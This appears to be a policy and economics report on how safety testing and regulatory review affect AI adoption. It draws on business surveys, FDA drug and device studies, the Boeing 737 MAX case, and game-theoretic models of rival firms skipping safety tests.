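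Larger firms are slightly more likely to cite concerns about privacy and law. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports Eurostat's figures as shares of all firms in each size group, so the percentages are much lower than those above. Among firms with 250 or more staff, 9.3% cited data protection and 8.1% cited legal uncertainty, compared with 8.0% and 7.5% of firms with 50 to 249 staff. Fewer firms in both groups cited cost (5.5–5.7%).

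Results differ in surveys elsewhere, partly because they cover different firms. In North Carolina, about 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI said it wasn't applicable to their work, according to the NC Department of Commerce. About 22% cited privacy or security concerns, the same share as cited lack of knowledge, and about 7% cited cost. Eurostat would not have put its question to many of these firms because they had never considered AI, which helps explain why so many more of them saw no use for it.

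The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the barriers firms most often cite are no identified need for AI and limited skills. Fewer firms cite ethical concerns, but those that do rate them as the most serious barrier. Safety may therefore delay a minority of organisations a great deal while hardly affecting the rest, a difference that the average delay would hide.

Australia is the outlier. The Australian government's *AI adoption insights* reports that around 65% of small and medium-sized businesses not adopting AI said they distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep a human in control. The survey combined these two answers. For owners who distrust AI's decisions, the obstacle is too little checking, and better evidence of safety might persuade them. Owners who want a person to decide may never change their minds.

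These answers don't measure how many months safety checks add. "Lack of expertise" could mean that nobody at the firm can operate the software or that nobody can judge whether it is safe, and only the latter concerns assurance. People also tend to choose reasons that sound respectable, so a manager may blame data protection law rather than admit that nobody wants to change how the office works. According to MIT Sloan, inertia and the cost of adjusting may be the biggest barriers, as they were with word processors and the internet, although that view rests on older data.

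Comparing firms' plans with their later use of AI gives a limited test of how often checks cause unexpected delays. Near the start of 2025, about 9% of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the share using it by the end of June was in line with that, the Federal Reserve notes. At the end of 2025, the expected share was over 20%, and the actual share two quarters later was just over 21%. If long reviews often delayed firms unexpectedly, actual use should have fallen short of expectations. However, firms that adopted AI without planning to could have offset those that were delayed. Firms may also already allow for reviews in their plans.

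### Three natural comparisons

Surveys record opinions, so a better way to measure how much safety checks slow adoption would be to compare similar places or products that differ only in how long the checks take. Three cases come fairly close, but none isolates the effect of safety testing.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The block lasted about four weeks, close to the 30-day hold in the Bass example.

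The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy, where ChatGPT had been suspended, with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, using data from the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Because the suspension was sudden and applied to one country, the comparison is a good measure of what happens when existing users briefly lose a product, but it is a poor guide to a delay before release, when nobody yet depends on the product and no foreign version is available through a virtual private network.

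**Late launches in the European Union.** Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024, but most reached iPhones in the EU about five months later. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

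A researcher could compare use of these products in EU countries with use in similar countries that got them earlier, and estimate how much of the initial gap remained a year later. That would show whether a late launch only delays adoption or also slows it. But the estimate wouldn't measure the effect of safety testing, because privacy or competition law caused these delays, and a company can also hold back a product to put pressure on a regulator.

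National figures suggest that late launches haven't kept Europeans from using AI. Microsoft estimates reported by IT之家 put AI use at close to 50% in both France and Ireland in the second quarter of 2026, well above the 33.0% in the United States. People who have to wait for one company's feature can usually use a competitor's. But the figures count anyone using any AI, so they wouldn't show a lag in a single product or in medical uses.

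FedRAMP 20x is the most promising case to study because it changes the length of the check itself, from a year or more to weeks if it meets its goal. If agencies started using similar services much sooner under the new route, the old review must have been delaying them. If they started only slightly sooner, other work such as budgeting, contracts and training probably determined when they could start.

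The services that try the new route first are likely to be the ones that find it easiest, so a simple comparison would make the route look faster than it is for other services. The new route also relies on automated checks, so if agencies change their behaviour, the cause might be better evidence rather than the shorter wait.

### When checking is hard, do organisations wait or skip it?

So far we have assumed that organisations complete safety checks before they adopt AI. Two influential accounts of AI's economic effects disagree about whether organisations will do this.

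*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes three stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of methods, the building of products, and diffusion, when organisations rearrange their work around those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists safety as a limit on diffusion, along with learning curves, changes to organisations, and laws and norms.

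They argue that where an error can injure someone or cost a lot of money, an organisation needs evidence that the system works in its own setting. Much of that evidence comes only from use, so the organisation has to start small, see what goes wrong and expand gradually. A more capable model doesn't remove this step, because the uncertainty is about how the model behaves among real patients or drivers. Their main example is self-driving cars, where this loop between adoption and improvement took decades.

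Narayanan and Kapoor attribute only part of the lag to safety. Their later restatement, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* specifically disputes the claim that safety worries will make people wait a long time, perhaps decades, before they are willing to use advanced AI.

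One of the essay's own examples supports the critics, because it shows hospitals using a poorly checked system with very sick patients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this failure as a reason for caution.

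Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become common. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and on how long mistakes take to show. As the gap widens, more tasks enter what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

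A firm that waits to verify an AI system before deploying it gives up savings that a competitor can get by going ahead. If the system fails, much of the harm falls on customers or the public, so deploying it unverified can be profitable even when it is bad for society. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI, since two systems with the same blind spots can agree on a wrong answer.

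An example with invented numbers shows when each account should hold. A tool would save an insurer $50,000 a month. Checking it would take six months and cost $100,000, so the total cost, including $300,000 in lost savings, would be $400,000. The tool has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would do $20 million of damage, and the check would have an 80% chance of catching it. The check would therefore prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $800,000, of expected damage.

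The insurer should check if it would pay for all the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If its customers would bear three-quarters of the damage, checking saves the insurer only $200,000, so it is better off skipping the check, as Catalini and colleagues predict. A one-month check at the same fee would cost $150,000 in total, so the insurer would run it even while bearing only a quarter of the damage. Laws that require the check or make the insurer liable would also change the decision.

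*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theoretical paper that cites the early history of AI products as consistent with its argument. The first systems to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. This history fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account equally well, because mistakes in these uses usually have minor consequences. The two accounts differ about tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to see.

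There is some evidence that workers use AI before their firms formally approve it. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of US firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers sometimes use it where the firm has not adopted it. A firm that hasn't adopted a tool is unlikely to have checked it properly. But the leading uses are writing, searching for information and analysing documents, and a careful worker can often check the results. People do seem to bypass slow institutions, but this is only weak evidence that they will do so when a mistake could kill someone.

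Makers of safety-critical software seem to adopt AI without much delay, but checking its output reduces the benefit every day they use it. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that write software for machinery, electronics and similar products. The companies were trying out AI to write code and tests, while their engineers reviewed what it produced. One participant said that a developer couldn't just take the AI's code and had to rewrite it. The interviewees were few and already worked on AI projects, so the study can't show how common this practice is.

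Adoption statistics can't settle the disagreement because they don't distinguish a firm that spent a year checking its system from one that skipped the check. If Catalini and colleagues are right, the industries where checking is hardest could show some of the shortest adoption lags, so fast adoption there wouldn't be evidence that checks are quick or cheap.

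## What happened when drugs, medical devices and aircraft were approved faster?

Evidence on drugs and medical devices is better than evidence on AI adoption because regulators record when they approved each product and what harm people later reported. Economists can use these records to study how faster approval affected safety.

A regulator can speed up approval by spending more reviewer time on applications, setting a deadline, or asking for less evidence. More reviewer time brought drugs to patients sooner with no measured rise in harm, although the studies could have missed rare or slow harms. Drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before a deadline seem to have had more safety problems later. Asking for less evidence went well for old, familiar devices whose makers had to fear lawsuits, but the results for newer devices are less reassuring.

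### More reviewers

In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Hiring more reviewers can speed up approval without reducing the time spent examining each drug. Suppose a hypothetical application spends 20 months at the agency, 14 in a queue and 6 under review. If the agency hires enough people to cut the queue to 2 months, the drug comes out a year earlier and still gets 6 months of review. The test power β, here the chance of catching an unsafe drug, stays the same.

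Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales and review times to estimate the value of the user-fee laws, compared with having no such laws. They estimated a gain of $14–31 billion, including $7–11 billion for drug companies. They calculated that this was equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life saved, while at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called the 56,000 an extreme upper bound because they had attributed all those withdrawals to the laws and assumed that the drugs helped nobody.

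Both ends of the range for years of life saved equal the dollar gain divided by $100,000, so the figures include company profit and are not a count of patients who lived longer. The laws also changed staffing and deadlines together, and no one observed what would have happened without them.

A bigger problem with the estimate of harm is that it may be far too low, as the painkiller Vioxx illustrates. Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew it after researchers found that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA to estimate that Vioxx caused 1,349 deaths. The epidemiologist David Graham and colleagues instead compared Vioxx users with people on other painkillers in a large Californian health plan. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 serious heart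 attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. At about 16 years of life per death, that is a loss of between 630,000 and a million years of life. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model with many assumptions.

Whether years of faster drug reviews did more good than harm depends on one mistake, the approval of the widely prescribed drug Vioxx. Vioxx counts against faster review only if a slower review would have stopped it, which nobody has shown. On the figures most favorable to faster review (310,000 years of life gained from it and 630,000 lost to Vioxx), slower review would have done better overall if it had more than about a 49% chance of keeping Vioxx off the market. On the least favorable figures, a 14% chance would have been enough.

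The FDA's breakthrough therapy designation is a cleaner test of the effect of reviewers' time. Since 2012, senior FDA staff have given close advice on trial design to companies with promising drugs for serious conditions. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. Congress provided no extra money, so the agency took the staff time from its other work.

The FDA gives the breakthrough designation to the most promising drugs, so comparing them with all other drugs would be misleading. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2022), Chandra, Kao and colleagues therefore matched breakthrough drugs with drugs from before 2012 that would probably have earned the designation had it existed. They matched on features such as the disease treated and known safety risks, and matched ordinary drugs with earlier ones in the same way. They then compared the change over time in the breakthrough group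 with the change in the ordinary group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups equally. Their data covered 396 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018.

The designation cut the time from the start of the final large trials to the application by 23%, or about a year. The rate of reported side effects, adjusted for the number of prescriptions filled, did not detectably increase. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 20% in the monthly rate, but not a smaller one. Stern (2024), one of the same researchers, later used comparison drugs that FDA experts had chosen and found a 30% cut in late-stage development time.

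Chandra and colleagues tracked side effects for only two to six months after approval, whereas Vioxx was on sale for about five years. Final-stage trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Researchers normally use both precautions to guard against bias. So although the law required the same standard of evidence, some of the time saved probably came from simpler trials.

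Chandra and colleagues, one of whom worked at the FDA, argue that simpler trials are sometimes better. If doctors know well how a fatal disease progresses without treatment, giving some patients a placebo may be unnecessary or unethical. Patients may also be more willing to join a trial if they know they will get the drug. There is some evidence that the advice from senior staff itself mattered, since companies with little experience saved the most time in the final stage. Drugs in an older fast-track programme, which offers nearly everything except that advice, showed no similar saving.

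### Deadlines

Deadlines reduce review time for the applications that need it most. In 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within 6 months for priority drugs. Reviewers can finish an easy application well before the deadline, but they may still have open questions about a difficult one when time runs out.

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadlines. In their original figures, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

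FDA staff objected that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by the conclusion. Withdrawals are so rare that moving a few drugs between groups can change the result a lot. This is also why the original interval was so wide. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems, this time counting severe warnings and safety alerts as well as withdrawals.

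Even with perfect data, the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, because a drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review and may also be more likely to hurt people. KFF Health News reported that, in the 2008 study, these drugs also did worse than drugs that got additional time and scrutiny. Those drugs took long to review too, so difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation. It remains possible, because reviewers decide which applications to hold past the deadline, and they may hold the ones where more time would help.

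### Less evidence

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence before it goes on sale, and approval costs the maker about $75 million on average. Class II devices usually go through the lighter 510(k) process, which costs about $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies.

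The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these device types before and after the move with three other groups: types with a similar history, types for similar illnesses, and types that the FDA moved later.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
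| Patents filed | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent filings |
| Reported hospitalisations | Possible rise, not statistically significant | Down 61–71% |
| Reported deaths | No clear change | Down 40–70%, from 0.2 a year |

Devices got safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them, which Rogers explains mainly by legal liability. In the 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared the product. After the device moved to Class I, the maker lost that defence and had more to gain from preventing injuries.

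Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have assets that injured patients can win in court, than at small ones, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy. Rogers also found no detectable change in safety after the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, when their makers had already lost the defence.

Experience with the device also seems to matter. Rogers estimated that after the FDA moved a device type to a lower-risk class, serious events became a smaller share of all reports only if the type had existed for more than about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). For younger types, the estimated share grew. These thresholds are rough, and when Rogers measured serious events another way, the link with age was only marginally significant for Class III devices and not significant for Class II.

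The study's biggest limitation is that the FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it already considered relatively safe, so the results can't show what would happen with a random device, let alone a new and risky one. Only 12 device types moved from Class III to II on the FDA's own initiative, which makes a moderate increase in harm hard to detect. Most of the safety results also use yearly counts of reports rather than rates per patient, although a subset of the Class II devices gave similar results when Rogers adjusted for use.

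The drug and device studies measure harm in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the three methods. But the pattern fits what reviewers know when they decide. Extra staff can speed up a review without making it less thorough, while a deadline cuts reviews short where the most questions remain. A lower standard of evidence always gives reviewers less information, but for a device that hospitals have used for 60 years, another trial would probably have taught them very little.

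### How long trials change what companies develop

Slow approval also affects which products companies try to make. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies US cancer research, where companies usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer. Trials therefore take longest for patients who would survive for many years anyway.

One prostate cancer trial tested a treatment for advanced cancer, took 3 years and had a private sponsor. Another tested a treatment for early cancer and took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, which drug companies usually file when they discover a drug. If each trial had started on the day of the application, a company would have had 17 years of exclusive sales left after the short trial and 2 after the long one.

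The same pattern appears across cancers, with more trials from 1973 to 2011 for patients who had lower survival rates. Researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. They ran just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

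That could just mean that scientists have better ideas for treating late cancers. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts whether patients will benefit, so researchers don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. They also found that private companies avoided long trials more strongly than public funders did. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

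Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials discouraged companies from developing treatments. This figure is much less certain than the finding that companies do less research when trials are long, because it depends on a model of what research they would otherwise have done and how well it would have worked. The study also can't separate the effect of patents from the effect of managers who care too much about quick returns.

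Testing a drug against a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, can save years, but it helps patients only if the measurement predicts that outcome. The amount of virus in the blood works as a surrogate for HIV drugs. A poor surrogate would lead to useless drugs being approved quickly, and quick stand-in tests for AI carry a similar risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

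None of these studies examines how a rival's product affects safety checks. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of this effect, but it is only one case.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new, more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's main short-haul plane. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. An amended certificate lets the regulator focus on what has changed since the earlier model.

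One change was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor led MCAS to force the plane into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

The committee's investigators traced part of the problem to competition, which put Boeing's staff under intense pressure to keep costs down and the programme on schedule. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the finding that this pressure "was visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme. The investigators also found that Boeing withheld important information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and hid the existence of MCAS from pilots.

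Speed can weaken a check in a different way here. The FAA's reviewers were missing facts they needed, so β could fall without the agency lowering its legal standard or shortening its review. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reported that the investigators also questioned the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' own employees do some of the certification work. These employees are checking planes that their employer wants to deliver on time.

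Competition was one of several causes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five factors from the committee's final report: production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the people representing the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan.

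Investigators also studied the Boeing 737 MAX because it crashed. Other manufacturers may have faced just as much pressure from rivals and still produced safe aircraft, which don't prompt 18-month inquiries. The case therefore shows one way that pressure from a rival can weaken certification, but not how often that happens or whether Boeing would have found the fault if Airbus had never launched the A320neo.

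### What carries over to AI

Safety testing can miss rare harms from AI models, just as it can with drugs. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, which would injure 100 people for every million who take the drug. Popular AI models also reach millions of people, often much sooner after release than a new drug does.

The harm from Vioxx was also hard to detect because heart attacks are common, so a doctor treating one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. Graham and colleagues could estimate the harm only by comparing users with similar people who took something else. Similarly, if a chatbot slightly worsened its users' depression, even a developer that read every conversation could not tell which users would have got worse anyway.

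AI developers, like drug companies, need to keep learning about safety after release, and counting complaints is a poor way to do it. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that reporting systems typically miss about 94% of adverse drug reactions. Unlike drug companies, AI developers can monitor how people use their products. But they usually see only the conversation, and if someone follows bad advice and ends up in hospital, the evidence is in the hospital's records.

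The effect of long trials on research may also carry over to AI, even though AI companies depend less on patents. The effect depends on how much of a product's profitable life the check uses up. If a model leads the market for six months (an invented figure), a four-week evaluation that delays its release uses up about 15% of that time. A 3-year drug trial uses up the same share of a 20-year patent. So even checks that are short by medical standards could steer AI developers towards products whose safety they can show quickly.

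Other features of these industries have no close equivalent in AI. A drug stays the same after approval, so evidence from its fifth year on sale still applies to what patients took in the first. AI developers replace or update their models within months, and each change makes some of the older evidence less relevant. The device results are especially hard to use as an argument for lighter checks on AI, because Rogers's lowest age threshold is about 30 years and ChatGPT came out in 2022.

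Drug companies need approval to sell a new drug and must all meet the same standard, so when the FDA speeds up its reviews, it does so for all of them. In the United States and the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models generally decide for themselves when a model is ready, so a careful developer can lose time to its rivals. AI medical devices are an exception, since most need FDA clearance. For other AI systems, the Boeing 737 MAX may be a closer comparison than any drug, because Boeing's own employees did part of the safety checking while a rival was taking orders.

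Liability is also much less clear for AI. A patient with a faulty implant can usually find out who made it, but if a hospital's AI system gives a dangerous recommendation, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built the product or the hospital that installed it. Courts have decided few such cases. Rogers found large safety gains when device makers lost a legal defence and became more exposed to lawsuits. Without a similar change for AI companies, the closest precedent is the 2015 group of devices, which faced lighter checks and showed no measurable improvement in safety.

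## Why does a rival give a firm reason to test for less time?

Economists have modelled when the threat of losing customers to a rival makes a firm skip a test it would have run without competition. In their models, a rival can also make each firm hold back in the hope of learning from the other's mistakes.

### When waiting pays without a rival

Waiting is worthwhile only if something learned in the meantime could change the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and an industry that has already switched may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Society therefore does best to adopt gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage.

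Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster with the new technology, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

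A better technology should spread more slowly overall in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. But working through their formula year by year shows that the faster-growing technology should start spreading earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because the safest industries have more to gain from it. The most dangerous industries then have to wait longer. The example also assumes that the old and new technologies are equally good at the start, so there is little to lose by waiting in the early years. If the new technology were already much better, adoption should begin sooner.

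In this model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with harms that show up only in real use, which nobody can discover by waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. If society had no way to learn whether the system was harmful, it should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that using the system in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that society can then withdraw it. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.7 because only a harmless system stays in use. Adopting at once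 is therefore worth 0.5 overall, and it remains worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40%.

Fast adoption is much less attractive if society can't withdraw the system, because society would have to live with any harm it discovered. Gans finds that in this case even someone who expects the system to do more good than harm should hold back at first. A limited trial can still make sense for someone slightly more pessimistic, since it might show that wider use is safe.

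For AI, both kinds of learning matter. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people break into computers, but not whether pupils will put in less effort once every school has the model, because that depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. An extra month of testing is useful for the first kind of harm but does little for the second. Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) once it has published them.

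In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a compromise in which a lone developer tries its system on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. They give Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example. In their model, the developer learns the most from the first users. For example, if a trial with a million users were certain to produce useful evidence, one with 250,000 might have a 50% chance.

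Even without a rival, this developer may release too soon, because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose each user pays $100 and causes $300 of expected harm, of which the developer bears only $3. The developer then has no reason to run a trial, so it releases to everyone. Making it pay for all the harm would solve the problem if it also expected $300 of harm per user. But if it expects only $90, it expects to make $10 per user and still releases to everyone.

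Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system can go straight to the public or needs a trial. After a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues measure success in their model by the regulator's view of the risk, so the rule would also hold back good systems if the regulator were too pessimistic.

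### Adding a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms in the same market. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its system or tests it. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm releases it, so everyone learns that it is unsafe and the firm withdraws it. A firm that tested in the first period can release in the second. The test passes every safe system and may also pass an unsafe one.

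The unit of money is the profit a firm makes in one period from a safe system when it has the whole market. The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a firm's system is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | Cost to a firm with the whole market of releasing an unsafe system (its liability) | 5 |
| β | Test power | 1 |
| δ | Weight of second-period profits compared with first-period profits | 1 |
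| ρ | Correlation between the two firms' risks | 0 or 0.5 |
| k | Second-period market share of a firm that released first, if its rival joins later | 0.8 |

A firm with no rival would test first. If it released at once, its expected profit in the first period would be

(1 − λ) − λL = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

A firm that released without testing would earn 0.8 on average in the second period, because it would continue only if the system had proved safe. Testing first would earn it nothing in the first period and the same 0.8 in the second, because a perfect test reveals as much as a release. The firm would therefore earn 0.2 less overall by skipping the test.

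With a rival, the firm also has to consider how the two will share the market later. That depends on how often both systems turn out to be safe, which has the probability

μSS = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

The probability that both firms' systems are safe (μSS) rises from 0.64 when their risks are independent (ρ = 0) to 0.72 when the risks are partly shared (ρ = 0.5). Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, so a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a rival that also has one.

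Suppose the rival tests first. If both systems are safe, the firm gets a second-period share of *k* if it released early and one half if it also waited. If only its own system is safe, it gets the whole market either way, because the rival's test catches the fault. If its own system is unsafe, it earns nothing in the second period either way. Early release therefore changes the second-period profit by *k* − ½, and only when both systems are safe. The total gain from releasing first is

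(1 − λ) − λL + δμSS(*k* − ½)

This equals −0.2 + 0.72 × 0.3 = +0.016 when ρ = 0.5, and −0.2 + 0.64 × 0.3 = −0.008 when ρ = 0. The last term is the race pressure, since it would be zero for a firm without a rival. It grows as the two technologies become more alike.

The firm also has to consider what happens if the rival releases early. These are the expected profits over both periods:

| First-period choices | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
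|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.480 each | 0.440 each |
| One releases, the other tests | 0.472 for the firm that releases, 0.288 for the other | 0.456 for the firm that releases, 0.224 for the other |
| Both release | 0.380 each | 0.340 each |

When ρ is 0.5, a firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.456 instead of 0.440 if the rival tests, and 0.340 instead of 0.224 if the rival also releases early. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms skip the test and earn 0.340 each, although each would have earned 0.440 if both had tested.

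When ρ is 0, it is stable for both firms to test or for both to release, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to release will release too, because testing alone would earn it 0.288 instead of 0.380. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. In this example, then, having different technologies makes it possible for the firms to avoid a race, but only if each trusts the other to test.

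### How much depends on the numbers

The values in the example are very close to the tipping point. The change in correlation reverses the sign of the gain from releasing first only if the liability, L, is between about 4.96 and 5.08. The gain is positive at both values of ρ below that range and negative at both above it, although the firms could still race out of fear of each other until L passes about 6.2 (for ρ = 0.5). In practice, nobody can estimate an AI company's liability for a catastrophe precisely enough to tell whether it falls within that range.

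The first-mover share, *k*, has a larger effect than the similarity of the technologies, ρ. Raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds at least 0.064 to the gain, while raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.024. If customers switched freely, *k* would be one half and the race pressure would disappear, however similar the technologies were.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why *k* could be high for AI. Early users provide data that help the developer improve its model, and people may not want to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. A developer can also use its best model to build the next one faster, but it can do this internally while testing continues. Only the part of the lead that comes from having customers gives a developer reason to cut testing before release. Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the data advantage can be weak, for example when data from additional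 users soon stop improving the model much.

Liability can't always remove the distortion. A single firm's incentives match society's if its liability L equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm to society from an unsafe system and C is the benefit to consumers from a safe one. If C is 2 and D is 15, this gives a liability of 5, as in the example. A single firm then tests first, which is also best for society. With two firms and ρ = 0.5, both release untested systems at the same liability.

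Choi and colleagues suggest reducing race pressure through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These would give customers alternatives and lower *k*. But if many firms built their products on the same open model, their risks would become more alike and ρ would rise, increasing race pressure. The researchers also suggest giving academics more computing power and data, which might produce a wider range of technologies. Because these measures may not be enough, they also see a case for direct regulation.

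In the model, a firm either tests for a whole period or doesn't test at all, so we can't use it to predict whether a rival would make a firm cut a four-week evaluation to three. The model also assumes that an unsafe system reveals itself soon after release and that the harm then stops. The painkiller Vioxx was sold for about five years before its risks became clear and it was withdrawn. If a fault in an AI system stayed hidden that long, the firm could keep selling the system and gaining market share. This would give the firm more reason to release early, even though doing so would be more dangerous for everyone else.

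### When each firm waits for the other

The example assumed a perfect test, so a firm had nothing to learn from its rival's release. With a weaker test, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and see whether problems appear. Waiting is most useful when the two systems share the same faults.

Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), so either both systems are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 25%, the test catches 75% of unsafe systems, and *k* is only 0.6. L is still 5 and δ is still 1. In the model of Choi and colleagues, these values give the following results:

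- If one firm releases first, it has an expected loss of 0.05. The other waits, learns for certain whether its own system is safe, and earns 0.30.
- If both test, each earns about 0.10.
- If both release, each earns about 0.13.

A firm that releases first would lose 0.05 instead of earning 0.10. If it expects its rival to release, it would rather wait and earn 0.30. Both firms therefore test and earn about 0.20 together, less than the 0.25 they would have earned if at least one had released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The firm that waits could solve the problem by paying the other to go first, but competitors rarely make such deals.

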